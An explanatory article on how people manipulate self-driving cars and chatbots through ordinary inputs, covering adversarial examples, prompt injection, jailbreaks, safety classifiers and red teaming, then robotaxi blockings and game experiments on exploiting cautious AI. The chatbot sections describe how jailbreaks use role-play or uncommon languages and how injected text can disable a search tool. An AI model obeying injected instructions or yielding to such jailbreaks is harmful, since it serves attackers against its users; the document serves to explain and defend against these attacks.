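# How people deliberately manipulate self-driving cars and chatbots, and how both are tested and audited against it

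## How a person can manipulate a self-driving car or a chatbot through its ordinary inputs

Self-driving cars and chatbots are machine-learning systems, so their behaviour comes largely from patterns in training data and only partly from rules written by engineers. Both constantly take input from strangers. A car's cameras record whatever is in the street, and a chatbot accepts whatever a user types. Someone who wants either system to misbehave can try to do it through the input alone. Without breaking into a computer, people have stopped robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers with no human driver) with traffic cones, researchers have fooled sign-recognition models with stickers, and Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse in 2016.

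Breaking into a system is different from manipulating it through its ordinary inputs. An intruder who steals a remote operator's password or alters a car's software exploits a fault in ordinary computing, and the owner can change the password or patch the software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, leaves such intrusions to the older cybersecurity literature. It classifies attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, which are much harder to patch because no single line of code defines a stop sign. Some attacks are hard to classify as either break-ins or manipulation through ordinary inputs. A laser pointer aimed at a camera reaches the car through its sensors, but it blinds the camera more than it misleads the model. In poisoning, an attacker plants material in the data that a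 developer will later train on, perhaps months before anyone uses the finished system.

Researchers were fooling spam filters this way by 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an efficient method that also worked on neural networks. Public warnings about cars came a little later. In 2017 MIT Technology Review complained that coverage of autonomous driving mostly ignored people who might want the cars to crash, such as an out-of-work truck driver, a former Uber driver or bored teenagers. Nobody had yet reported a hostile attack on a self-driving vehicle. Qayyum, Usama and colleagues (2019), in *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles*, traced the problem to the assumption that the data a model meets on the road will resemble its training data, which an adversary has no reason to respect. The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, from the same year, describes a hypothetical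 terrorist who uses a roll of tape to make cars across a city read stop signs as green lights. That scenario assumes that one misread sign is enough to change how a car drives, but this depends on what happens inside the car after the camera has seen the sign.

### How a robotaxi turns sensor data into motion

Engineers usually divide driving into perception (what is around the car), prediction (what those things will do next) and planning (what the car should do about it). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a well-documented current example.

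Waymo's perception system runs two neural networks side by side. One combines readings over time from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by bouncing lasers off things, and outputs a set of objects. The other is a vision-language model, which takes images and text together to interpret the meaning of the scene, and which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is burning up ahead, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but this second network can still contribute a signal to turn around. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo uses both networks because language-type models are slow, poor at judging exact positions, and prone to overlooking objects or reporting ones that aren't there.

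An outsider's input first reaches a self-driving car through its sensors, which can pick up anything in range, including an object that somebody put there on purpose. If the object causes the car's machine-learning model to make an error, it is an adversarial example, an input deliberately altered to cause such an error. In the textbook version, the attacker starts with an ordinary image *x*, such as a photo of a stop sign, and a wrong answer *t*, and looks for the smallest change *δ* for which the model's output *f*(*x* + *δ*) equals *t*. A person looking at the altered image still sees a stop sign. On a real street, the change also has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, which makes the attack much harder than altering a digital picture.

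A person can also manipulate a self-driving car without fooling its perception, for example by standing in front of a robotaxi. The network correctly detects the person, and the car stops, as its designers intended.

A third network, the driving planner, takes the output of the first two, predicts how other road users will move, and generates a path for the car. An outsider can influence it by stepping off the kerb or letting a car drift towards the lane. A separate layer then checks the path before the car follows it. Waymo describes this check only in general terms, so it is hard to know which false inputs it would catch. It should easily catch a path that ends at a wall in plain view of the lidar, but a missed sign at an empty junction looks much harder to catch. Tesla and Wayve describe designs closer to one single network, though Understanding AI suspects that the companies exaggerate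 the difference. The difference matters somewhat to testers, because with separate modules an engineer can check whether the first one found every object it should have.

When the scene stays ambiguous, the car can send a question to a human. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that might ask which lane an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site is meant to close. The remote worker looks at live camera feeds and a 3D view, then answers or proposes a path. The car stays in control and may stop if that seems safest. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 of these workers on duty for 3,000 vehicles. In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo wrote that an exchange takes seconds and that the cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before any answer arrives.

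All seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that Waymo's remote staff are drivers "in a very real sense", even if they don't hold a steering wheel. A bystander can't contact these workers directly, but can make the scene around a car strange enough that the car requests their help. The worker then judges the scene largely through the same cameras the car uses.

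### How a chatbot turns a message into an answer

Developers first train a chatbot's model on enormous amounts of internet text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), then on a smaller set of example answers written by people. After that, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and the chatbot's model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. In safety training, developers use the same methods to teach the model to refuse certain requests. Refusal training curbs a harmful ability without necessarily removing it, so an attacker may be able to recover it. Outsiders can also influence the training itself, because much of the text comes from public web pages that anyone can write.

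The company that deploys a chatbot writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions such as "you are a helpful financial assistant". Software combines this prompt with the user's message, and often with documents or web pages the system has looked up, into one stream of text for the model. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems to this design, because data and instructions share a channel and text meant only as data can act as a command. They compare it to a decades-old database flaw that lets an intruder type a command into a form field.

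Prompt injection exploits that shared channel by placing text where a model will read it, so that the model treats it as an instruction from someone entitled to give one. The user can do this directly in the chat box. A stranger can do it indirectly by hiding the text in a web page or an email that the chatbot will later read, in which case the victim is often the user.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. Many hand-made jailbreaks exploit one of two weaknesses. Some exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse, for instance through role-play. Others put the request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training never covered, such as an uncommon language. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of forbidden requests, which makes it far more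 useful to an attacker than a trick for one question.

Many services add safety classifiers, separate models that check the request, the answer or both, and block what they classify as dangerous. If the main model fails against 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 5%, only 0.5% get through both, provided the two fail independently. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the failures may not be independent, because a disguise that works on one model can work on the other, and attackers can target the classifier as well. The company can also keep logs and ban accounts.

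Chatbots used to only give answers. In an agent, a system that uses a model to take actions, the model's output can also be a command to send an email or run a program, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Each web page an agent opens can therefore add a stranger's text to that input.

### Who attacks, and with what

A threat model states who might attack a system, what they want, and what access, knowledge and resources they have. To help readers judge how much to worry, it must also state what would happen if the attack succeeded. The threat models below, one for self-driving cars and one for chatbots, assume the least equipped attacker.

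| | Bystander facing a robotaxi | Anonymous chatbot user |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | Anyone on the street | Anyone who can open the service |
| **Goal** | Stop or delay the car; less often, make it drive wrongly | Get blocked content, embarrass the company, or extract the system prompt |
| **Access** | Whatever the sensors pick up | The text box, and any files the service accepts |
| **Knowledge** | None beyond how the car behaves in public | Usually none of the model's insides, but every reply is a clue |
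| **Cost** | An object or a few minutes, in view of the car's cameras | Time, perhaps a subscription, and the risk of a ban |
| **Consequence** | A stuck passenger or blocked street; at worst a collision | Text, whose harm depends on its use; with an agent, actions |

NIST's taxonomy sorts attackers' goals by what they damage. Blocking a robotaxi is an availability attack, because other people lose the use of the service. Making a car misread a stop sign violates integrity, because the system produces the attacker's result. Extracting private data or a hidden system prompt compromises privacy. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions. Most jailbreaks belong in this category. A blocked robotaxi doesn't quite fit the scheme, because a car that stops for a real obstacle has made no statistical error.

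An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the whole model, to black-box, where the attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. A black-box attacker can often build a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and then use that attack on the target. Models that anyone can download make this easier. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods can fool image classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries.

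The two columns of the table differ most in how many queries the attacker gets. A chatbot user can keep trying after repeated failures. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal) therefore means little unless it is clear what counts as an attempt. The bystander gets only a few tries before the car leaves or somebody intervenes, although a trick that works on one car will probably work on others running the same software.

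Real attackers may also use simpler methods than researchers do. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. A study of one web-page detector is weak evidence about cars or chatbots, but it is a reason to test them against simple attacks as well as sophisticated ones.

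### Why caution can be exploited

Designers commonly tell a system to stop, or refuse, when in doubt. Anyone who can create doubt can then make it stop or refuse.

A system can make two kinds of error when it judges an input. A false alarm is when it treats a harmless input as dangerous, such as when a car brakes for a drifting plastic bag or a chatbot refuses a nurse's question about overdoses. A missed attack is when it treats a hostile input as harmless. A safety classifier, for example, might give every message a danger score and block those above a threshold. Some harmless messages look alarming and some attacks look innocent, so their scores overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless messages.

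In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million harmless messages and 100 attacks a day. At one threshold, it blocks 0.1% of the harmless messages, or 1,000, and catches 90 attacks. At a stricter threshold, it blocks 1%, or 10,000, and catches 98. The stricter threshold catches eight more attacks but wrongly blocks 9,000 more harmless messages, or 1,125 for each extra attack caught. That is well worth it if the attack would yield instructions for a weapon, but clearly not if it would yield a rude poem.

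An attacker can make something hostile look innocent or something innocent look alarming. The Belfer Center listed the second aim in 2019, in which an attacker sets off false alarms until the owner loses faith in the system and switches it off.

Waymo has run into both errors with no attacker involved. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they also sent a spike of requests for confirmation, which created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Waymo responded by giving the cars information about outages so that they proceed more decisively. A handful of pranksters could hardly cause disruption on the scale of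 a blackout, but they would create the same bottleneck if many cars requested confirmation and few people were available to answer.

The opposite error happened in Austin in January 2026, when a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, found that a worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. Senator Markey's office cites the incident to challenge the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. A single case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a remote worker's mistake can cause a car that has correctly stopped to drive on when it shouldn't.

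Provoking a chatbot to refuse a request is mostly pointless in a user's own conversation, because only that user loses an answer. It becomes an attack when the text that provokes the refusal reaches someone else's conversation. Researchers have shown that an instruction planted in outside material can disable a chatbot's search tool for a legitimate user by stating that the chatbot may not use it.

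Better detection can reduce both errors at once by separating harmless inputs from hostile ones more accurately. But adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labeled attack examples to the training data, usually makes a model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Tests, red teams, audits and safety cases

A test runs a system on chosen inputs and compares the results with what should have happened. A tester might show a car 500 altered signs and count how many it misreads. The count is evidence of how the car handles those signs and attacks much like them.

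In red teaming, people or programs attack a system for its owner or a regulator. The main advantage over a fixed test is that the attackers can change their approach when something fails. Vassilev and colleagues report that one pair of researchers bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples, and that another group defeated 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each. They also warn that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, money or luck could find. A red team can therefore prove that a system has a weakness, but if it finds none, how reassuring that is depends on how much effort it made.

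An audit is a check against stated criteria by someone independent of the developer, and it can cover the organisation as well as the machine. Waymo told Senator Markey that TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited its remote assistance programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at a facility watching training and daily work, and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed an industry consortium's guidance. The wrong answer about the school bus came afterwards. This is consistent with the audit's findings, because an audit of procedures does not certify every decision staff make under them.

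A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its evidence can include test results, red-team findings and audits. To cover deliberate interference, it has to specify the attacker, because showing that a car is safe against a passer-by with a traffic cone takes quite different evidence from showing that it is safe against a laboratory with a copy of its sign detector.

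## Robotaxis stopped by traffic cones and by people standing in front of them

In early July 2023, the San Francisco activist group Safe Street Rebel posted a TikTok video showing how to disable a robotaxi by placing a traffic cone on its bonnet. Taylor (2023) reported in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the group was campaigning against the expansion of Waymo and Cruise in the city. Cruise, which General Motors owned, ran 100 cars there by day and 300 by night, according to the local broadcaster KQED. Waymo had about 100 on the road at any time.

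The activists objected to San Francisco being used as a testing ground. They spoke to NPR only anonymously because it was unclear whether coning a car was legal. In a broadcast carried by Wyoming Public Media (2023), an organiser said the group wasn't against technology, and many members described themselves as tech workers. Manissa Maharawal, an anthropologist at American University who studies such protests, told NPR that residents have very little say when companies try out products on their streets. Some residents had earlier thrown rental scooters into the Bay.

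That August, California let both companies offer rides around the clock. Within weeks, and without interference from activists, a driverless car sank into wet cement, nearly a dozen blocked streets after a concert, and a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. One protester said the group hardly needed cones to show how vulnerable the cars were.

Other people soon interfered with the cars without any stated cause. In February 2024 a crowd in San Francisco surrounded an empty Waymo and threw a firework inside. That June somebody slashed tyres across the fleet over three days. SFist (2024) reported that the cars' cameras had filmed the slashing and that prosecutors charged a 36-year-old man with 17 counts of vandalism. A slashed tyre would disable any car, so this kind of vandalism reveals little about self-driving software. Blocking a car reveals more because the result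 depends on how the software responds to a person.

Blocking also frightened riders. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo bullying is suddenly a trend. Can the company stop it?* described several cases from the summer and autumn of 2024. In one, men stood in front of a robotaxi and tried to get the phone number of the woman inside, and in another, a group spray-painted the windows of an occupied car. Waymo called such events "exceedingly rare" among hundreds of thousands of monthly trips.

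The most detailed account of an attack on riders dates from January 2026. Doug Fulop, a tech worker, was riding home through San Francisco with two other passengers when a man crossed in front of the car, doubled back and began screaming at them. He punched the windows, tried to lift the car, and shouted that he wanted to kill them for giving money to a robot. The passengers called the police and Waymo's support line. Erin Griffith reported in The New York Times that Waymo told them it would not manually direct the car away while someone was standing nearby, and that they would be fine with the doors locked. After about six minutes, bystanders began cheering the man on, which distracted him. The car left once he had moved far enough away. A police report supported Fulop's account. Waymo called the attack a "rare occurrence" and said its staff had stayed on the phone throughout.

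Riders misbehave too. In July 2026, Waymo alerted police in San Mateo, California, to two 15-year-olds who were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns in one of its cars. *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) reports that the car stopped in a parking lot and waited until officers came. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) describes the case as one of several involving video surveillance of passengers. Riders are much easier to trace than strangers on the street because someone booked the car through an account and cameras record the cabin. The teenagers didn't make the car drive wrongly, but their case matters to any proposal to let riders control a car in an emergency.

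### The man with the eggs in Denver

Waymo began carrying passengers in Denver in September 2026, with just over 100 vehicles. By late November, its investigators had told police that the same man had trapped its cars and thrown eggs at them in about 30 recorded incidents. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos*, drawing on the local outlet Denverite, reports that the man stops his Toyota Corolla in front of a Waymo, takes cones from the boot and places them around the Waymo. Sometimes he leaves the cones behind. At other times, according to the police report, he throws the eggs from his seat in the Corolla.

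Waymo sought charges over seven of the incidents. Denver prosecutors declined at first, calling it a civil matter because they saw no damage and therefore no crime. They have since begun gathering evidence of possible damage, according to Attack of the Fanboy. On 3 December, Stumpf wrote in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that it was still unclear whether they could charge the man.

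Reports differ on how much the eggings cost Waymo. Several outlets reported that cleaning and lost service had cost the company about $2,000 so far. Cuthbertson, in *Man accused of ‘trapping’ Waymos and pelting them with eggs*, gave a figure of $800 to $2,000 per vehicle, or at least $24,000 if all 30 vehicles needed cleaning. One passenger who was in a car during an egging said he was more shocked than scared, and doubted that the man had noticed him.

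The Corolla belongs to a company that leases cars to drivers for the ride-hailing service Lyft. Jalopnik infers that the man is angry about losing fares, which would make him much like the disgruntled former Uber driver MIT Technology Review imagined in 2017. But police haven't released his name, and a leased car's registration is weak evidence of a motive.

### Why the cars stop

When someone stands in front of the car, its driving planner has no acceptable path forward, so the car waits, even if the person is harmless and wants it to go. On a test ride in Denver in August 2026, an Axios (2026) reporter watched a Waymo stop for a woman who seemed about to cross outside a crosswalk. She waved it on twice, but it didn't move, and eventually she threw up her hands and crossed. Most human drivers would have understood the wave, but if the car obeyed every wave, strangers could send it forward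 at a bad moment.

Neither Waymo nor Cruise answered NPR's question about why a cone on the bonnet stops a car. According to Cuthbertson, the software treats the cone as an active construction hazard that it cannot pass. If so, the car detects the cone correctly but wrongly infers that there are roadworks. The cone's position probably contributes too, because a car can steer around a cone on the road, but one on the bonnet stays in front of it whichever way it turns. A remote worker may recognise the prank on camera but still be unable to remove the cone.

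In Denver, the cones stood on the road, with the man's own car in front. Either would make a cautious human driver hesitate, though the driver might get out and move the cones.

An attacker needs only a few seconds beside a slow or stopped car. Nobody can say how often these methods work, since no one has published the number of attempts that failed because a car drove around the cone or left in time. Safe Street Rebel's video shows successes, and Waymo's Denver count covers incidents in which the man reached a car.

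### Should a robotaxi be able to escape?

Griffith's article points out that a taxi driver would have driven away from Fulop's attacker. An escape manoeuvre would let a robotaxi drive away from an attack too, even with a person close to it.

Fulop's experience is a good argument for changing Waymo's policy of keeping a car stopped while someone blocks it. He thought the man attacking his car would eventually have broken a window if he had kept hammering on the same one. Running seemed unsafe, because the man was trying the doors and threatening to kill the passengers. The car's software doesn't let riders take over from the driver's seat. Fulop stopped using Waymo for a while, and said he would avoid it at night unless the company changed its policy. The policy may also encourage attacks, because anyone who knows about it knows they can hold a car in place for as long as they like.

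Other riders preferred the car's caution. In Los Angeles, five men on e-bikes surrounded a Waymo carrying Anders Sorman-Nilsson, a technology author, banged on the windows and demanded that he open up. They gave up after about five minutes. Sorman-Nilsson told Griffith that he had felt safe, and that a human driver might have panicked and escalated the situation or made him hand over his wallet. In 2024, Amina Green filmed two men standing in front of her car and harassing her. She felt like "a sitting duck" but still considered Waymo safer than riding with some human drivers.

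The main objection to letting a robotaxi drive away from an attacker is that a car moving off beside a person can crush a foot or knock someone under a wheel. Software would also have to distinguish an attacker from a drunk, a lost child or a friend saying goodbye, and harmless people far outnumber attackers. Waymo carried riders on 15 million trips in 2025. If, for illustration, someone lingered harmlessly beside the car on one trip in ten, there would be 1.5 million harmless encounters a year. A detector that misclassified one in a thousand of them as an attack would trigger 1,500 escapes next to innocent people. If there were 150 real attacks in the same year, false escapes would outnumber real ones by ten to one.

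Letting a human make the decision instead also has problems. A drunken 15-year-old could press an emergency button in the cabin. Remote workers make mistakes, as the one in Michigan did about the school bus. Attackers could also learn to provoke the manoeuvre, perhaps when another vehicle or a cyclist was passing.

A robotaxi with a single person in front of it could back away instead of waiting or driving at them. The Waymo carrying the Axios reporter made a similar move when the light changed and left it stranded in an intersection. It checked behind itself and backed up behind the line. Reversing wouldn't have helped Sorman-Nilsson, whose car had men all around it, and an attacker on foot can easily keep up with a car that reverses slowly. Still, backing up slowly seems reasonable when the sensors show a clear path. Pushing past a person is much harder to defend, especially as none of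 these accounts mentions an injured rider.

Testers could study such a retreat on a closed track with soft dummies. One dummy would block the car while a second, child-sized one moved behind the car just after it began to reverse. Testers could measure the time until the car got away, the smallest distance to each dummy, and the number of contacts. An auditor with access to Waymo's records could check how long real passengers waited and how soon staff called the police, which a track test can't show.

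### The crossing game

Well before these incidents, the planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball argued in a journal article, "Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities", that cautious cars would change how people behave around them. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) summarised the argument for a wider audience. The argument is based on the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians play a version of it at every crossing without a signal. They usually give way even when they have priority, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver, and the driver may be drunk or distracted.

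The logic is easy to see with some invented numbers. Let crossing at once be worth 1 to the pedestrian, waiting 0, and being hit −1,000. If the car yields with probability *p*, and hits the pedestrian whenever it doesn't yield, then stepping out has an expected value of

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1,000.

If human drivers yield 95% of the time, the expected payoff from stepping out is 0.95 − 50, or about −49, so a sensible pedestrian waits. If a robotaxi yields 99.99% of the time, the payoff is 0.9999 − 0.1, or about +0.9, so the pedestrian steps out. Stepping out and waiting are equally good when *p*, the chance that the car yields, is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. Making a car safer can therefore make it worthwhile for people to walk in front of it.

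Millard-Ball expected this to slow the cars in dense cities, and thought people might then walk or cycle more. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers, or welcome the change and build streets for pedestrians. The model does not include people who block a robotaxi out of spite.

The conclusion depends heavily on the penalty assigned to being hit. If it is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, which is arguably closer to how people value their lives, stepping out in front of the 99.99% car has an expected payoff of about −99, and the pedestrian should wait after all. A car that has already stopped is less dangerous, because its chance of lurching forward is tiny and a bump at walking pace would probably do much less harm. This may be why blockers pick cars at junctions and kerbs, where the expected payoff is heavily in their favour.

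The two ways to change the pedestrian's calculation are to make the car yield a little less reliably, which few people would accept on a public road, and to add a later penalty. In the example, stepping out is worth about 0.9, so a 1% chance of a penalty greater than 90 would make it unattractive. Someone who wants to delay the car may gain far more than 1, so the penalty would have to be larger too.

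### Experiments with cars that don't always give way

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a car that yields a little less reliably. Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the approach to a crossing point into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian each choose to move one square (slow) or two (fast). Each wants to save time, but both lose heavily if they arrive together. In the mathematical solution, both choose at random and become more likely to slow down as they get closer. The chance that the car keeps going never falls to zero, which is meant to deter pedestrians from pushing in every time.

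The experimenters put the model into a small one-person vehicle and asked 27 volunteers to make 20 crossings each. Of the 5,773 recorded data points, 572 involved a real conflict over who would go first. The pedestrian went first in 57% of these and the vehicle in 43%. The model closely matched how pedestrians became more likely to yield as they approached.

However, it matched only on a peculiar assumption. In the best fit, the volunteers behaved as if a collision were about as bad as waiting 3 seconds. The vehicle's software was set to 100 seconds, and Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions in real traffic. They suggest that the volunteers may have been avoiding the discomfort of a near miss more than an injury, or that they may have had little to fear. The vehicle moved at 0.2 metres a second, and an operator on board could cut the power at once. The operator made three emergency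 stops, and each time the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing the operator. These volunteers said they wouldn't have behaved so aggressively without that safeguard. Researchers can't ethically expose volunteers to a car that might hit them, so no experiment of this kind can show how people respond to a dangerous one.

*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2019) explores penalizing people later for taking advantage of a self-driving car. It describes an online game in which a human player and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whoever started closer had the right of way. Players earned 13 cents a round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took. In the control group, the car always backed off to avoid a collision, so a player could "bully" it by driving onto the bridge out of turn.

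In the experimental group the car followed a tit-for-tat rule. After a fair round it drove cooperatively. After a round in which the player had bullied it, it took the bridge first and crawled across, blocking the player for 18 seconds. The researchers calculated this response as a Stackelberg punishment, after a type of game in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower makes the best of it. If π is the car's policy and *M*(π) the player's best reply, the car chooses π to maximise its own reward *V*(car) while keeping the player's reward *V*(player) at or below a cap θ:

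maximise *V*(car; π, *M*(π)) subject to *V*(player; π, *M*(π)) ≤ θ.

The cap was two cents. Without a cap, the car's best policy would have been to bully every time. The harshest punishment would have been to block the bridge indefinitely.

Cooper and colleagues recruited American participants through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, with 18 in the control group and 37 in the experimental group. Each played 20 rounds. In the control group, 16 people bullied the car at least once, and all of them did it again. In the experimental group, 31 people bullied it at least once, and 17 of them (55%) did it again. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* = 0.0016). Only 32% of the control group called their own driving fair, but they kept bullying the car.

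The groups were small, and the punishing car also honked, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the punishment from that of the noise. Participants' comments suggest that the lost money mattered more than the honking. A bigger problem is that the player met the same car again in the next round, while a pedestrian who blocks a Waymo may not meet another for days. A fleet could punish that person later only by recognising them, which would mean tracking people's faces or number plates. Crawling across a real bridge would also delay everyone behind.

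### Experiments on exploiting cooperative AI

Both experiments assumed that people will take advantage of a cautious machine, but neither tested whether people treat machines worse than they treat each other. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this with short economic games for real money. Each participant played once, against either an anonymous person or an AI that the researchers had set to cooperate as often as human players did.

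In the Trust game, the first player can end the game immediately, which gives each player 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then share, which gives both 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so betraying the first player earned an extra 60 cents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, both players choose at the same time, and each can gain by defecting against a partner who cooperates. In the Stag Hunt, a player who defects against a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than they would have earned by cooperating.

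Karpus, Shirai and colleagues later repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan (*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 2025). The table gives the share of participants who cooperated.

| Game | Country | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | United States | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | United States | 69% | 56% |
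| Stag Hunt | United States | 86% | 80% |
| Trust, second player | Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Japan | 41% | 42% |

The American samples were 403 people for the Trust game and a little over 200 for each of the other games. The gap between cooperation with humans and with AI was by far the largest in the Trust game, where the odds of cooperating with an AI were 0.17 times the odds of cooperating with a human (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34). The gaps in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken were about 13 percentage points each and only modestly significant. The Stag Hunt showed no clear difference.

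In the Trust game, 83% of second players expected the AI to cooperate, compared with 79% for a human, so distrust doesn't explain the pattern. They took advantage of the AI even though they expected it to behave well, which the researchers call algorithm exploitation. They also knew that their partner had already cooperated, which put them in much the same position as a person who steps out in front of a robotaxi that has visibly stopped.

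In Japan, participants cooperated somewhat less with the AI in the Trust game, but the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma there was almost no gap. Those who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. The experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so it can't rule out that Japanese people exploit machines too. There is better evidence that they do so less than Americans, at least in the Trust game.

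Karpus and colleagues also cite a study that found that people exploited algorithms in the United Kingdom, and research in China in which people considered it more acceptable to mistreat automated vehicles than human-driven ones. The Chinese finding is about attitudes, which may differ from what people do in traffic.

### Do laboratory games predict behaviour on the street?

The bridge game results probably apply to everyday pushiness on the road to some extent. Players discovered by trial and error that the car would back off, and then took advantage of this. A driver who cuts off a Waymo at a stop sign has presumably learned the same thing. Ophelia Deroy, the senior researcher on the 2021 experiments, warns in LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* that autonomous cars will cause traffic jams if nobody lets them join the traffic.

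The games are a poor guide to the more serious incidents, because the players wanted money and people who attack robotaxis usually gain none. Cooperation with the AI did not drop sharply in the Stag Hunt, which suggests that players had no strong urge to beat machines even at their own expense. Yet the man in Denver, if the police report is right, used his own time and eggs to carry out about 30 attacks with no obvious gain. The games leave out anger, politics and the wish to amuse friends, because strangers play them alone at a keyboard.

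On the street, being filmed could also deter an attacker, while a cheering crowd, like the one in January, could encourage one. In the games, nobody received the AI's points, whereas a robotaxi may carry a passenger. People share more with a computer when they know that a human will receive the money, according to research that Karpus and colleagues cite. A visible passenger might therefore restrain some people, but Fulop's attacker was angry at the passengers. Karpus and colleagues leave open whether their results apply outside the games. Comparing blocked robotaxis per mile in Tokyo and San Francisco would be a fair test, if companies released the figures.

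### Who has the data

No public source gives the number of deliberate blockings per mile. Even a good figure would be hard to interpret, as a rough estimate for eggings in Denver shows. Waymo's cars now drive about 4 million miles a week. Spread over the 3,000 vehicles the company reported earlier in 2026, that is about 1,300 miles per car, so 100 cars would cover about 1.6 million miles in twelve weeks. Thirty eggings would then be about one per 53,000 miles. The fleet has probably grown since, which would mean fewer miles per car and a higher rate. But one man apparently accounts for all the eggings, so the rate might fall to nearly zero if he stopped.

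Official records mostly cover collisions because those are mostly what the rules require companies to report. In August 2025 a pedestrian in Los Angeles pushed a shopping cart into the side of a Waymo travelling at 18 miles an hour, which led to a report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A man who stands in front of a car for six minutes without damaging it may leave no such record. In another case, a cyclist touched a stationary Waymo, backed up, dropped the bicycle and fell to the ground. Waymo told California's motor vehicle department that the contact may have been intentional, and that it was reporting the event partly because a media report had alleged a crash.

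Databases of AI incidents have a different gap. *Waymo Slasher Charged with 17 Counts of Robotaxi Vandalism* (2024), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the San Francisco tyre slashing as background information because a human did the harm and the AI only recorded it. This rule makes sense for counting AI failures, but it leaves out many attacks on AI systems.

Police records are incomplete as well. The woman whose car two men blocked in 2024 told NBC Bay Area that she hadn't filed a report because she didn't think the police would do anything. In Denver, Waymo authorised its investigators to report seven of about 30 incidents. The company has by far the best data, since its cars film their surroundings and its staff answer riders' calls. Its investigators counted the incidents involving one man in Denver, so it could presumably count them for a whole city.

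Several of the people who have come to public attention are men in their thirties or forties whom police or prosecutors link to repeated attacks. A few persistent people may do much of the damage, but it is just as possible that companies and prosecutors pursue only persistent offenders, while hundreds of people who block a car once for a laugh never appear in any record. Motives are also unclear. Protesters burned Waymo cars in Los Angeles in June 2025 during demonstrations against immigration raids, but Fortune (2025) could not establish whether they chose the cars deliberately or burned them because they were in the way. Waymo declined to give a total for the damage.

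No one knows what deters attackers, either. Waymo has sued two people, including the alleged tyre slasher, from whom it sought compensation for nearly $22,000 in damage. In August 2025 the San Francisco District Attorney announced four further charges against a different man (*Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). One of the charges rests on earlier vandalism convictions, so if it is correct, those convictions didn't stop him. Cameras didn't stop the man in Denver either. But these are all cases in which deterrence failed, so they can't show how many people cameras and prosecutions discouraged.

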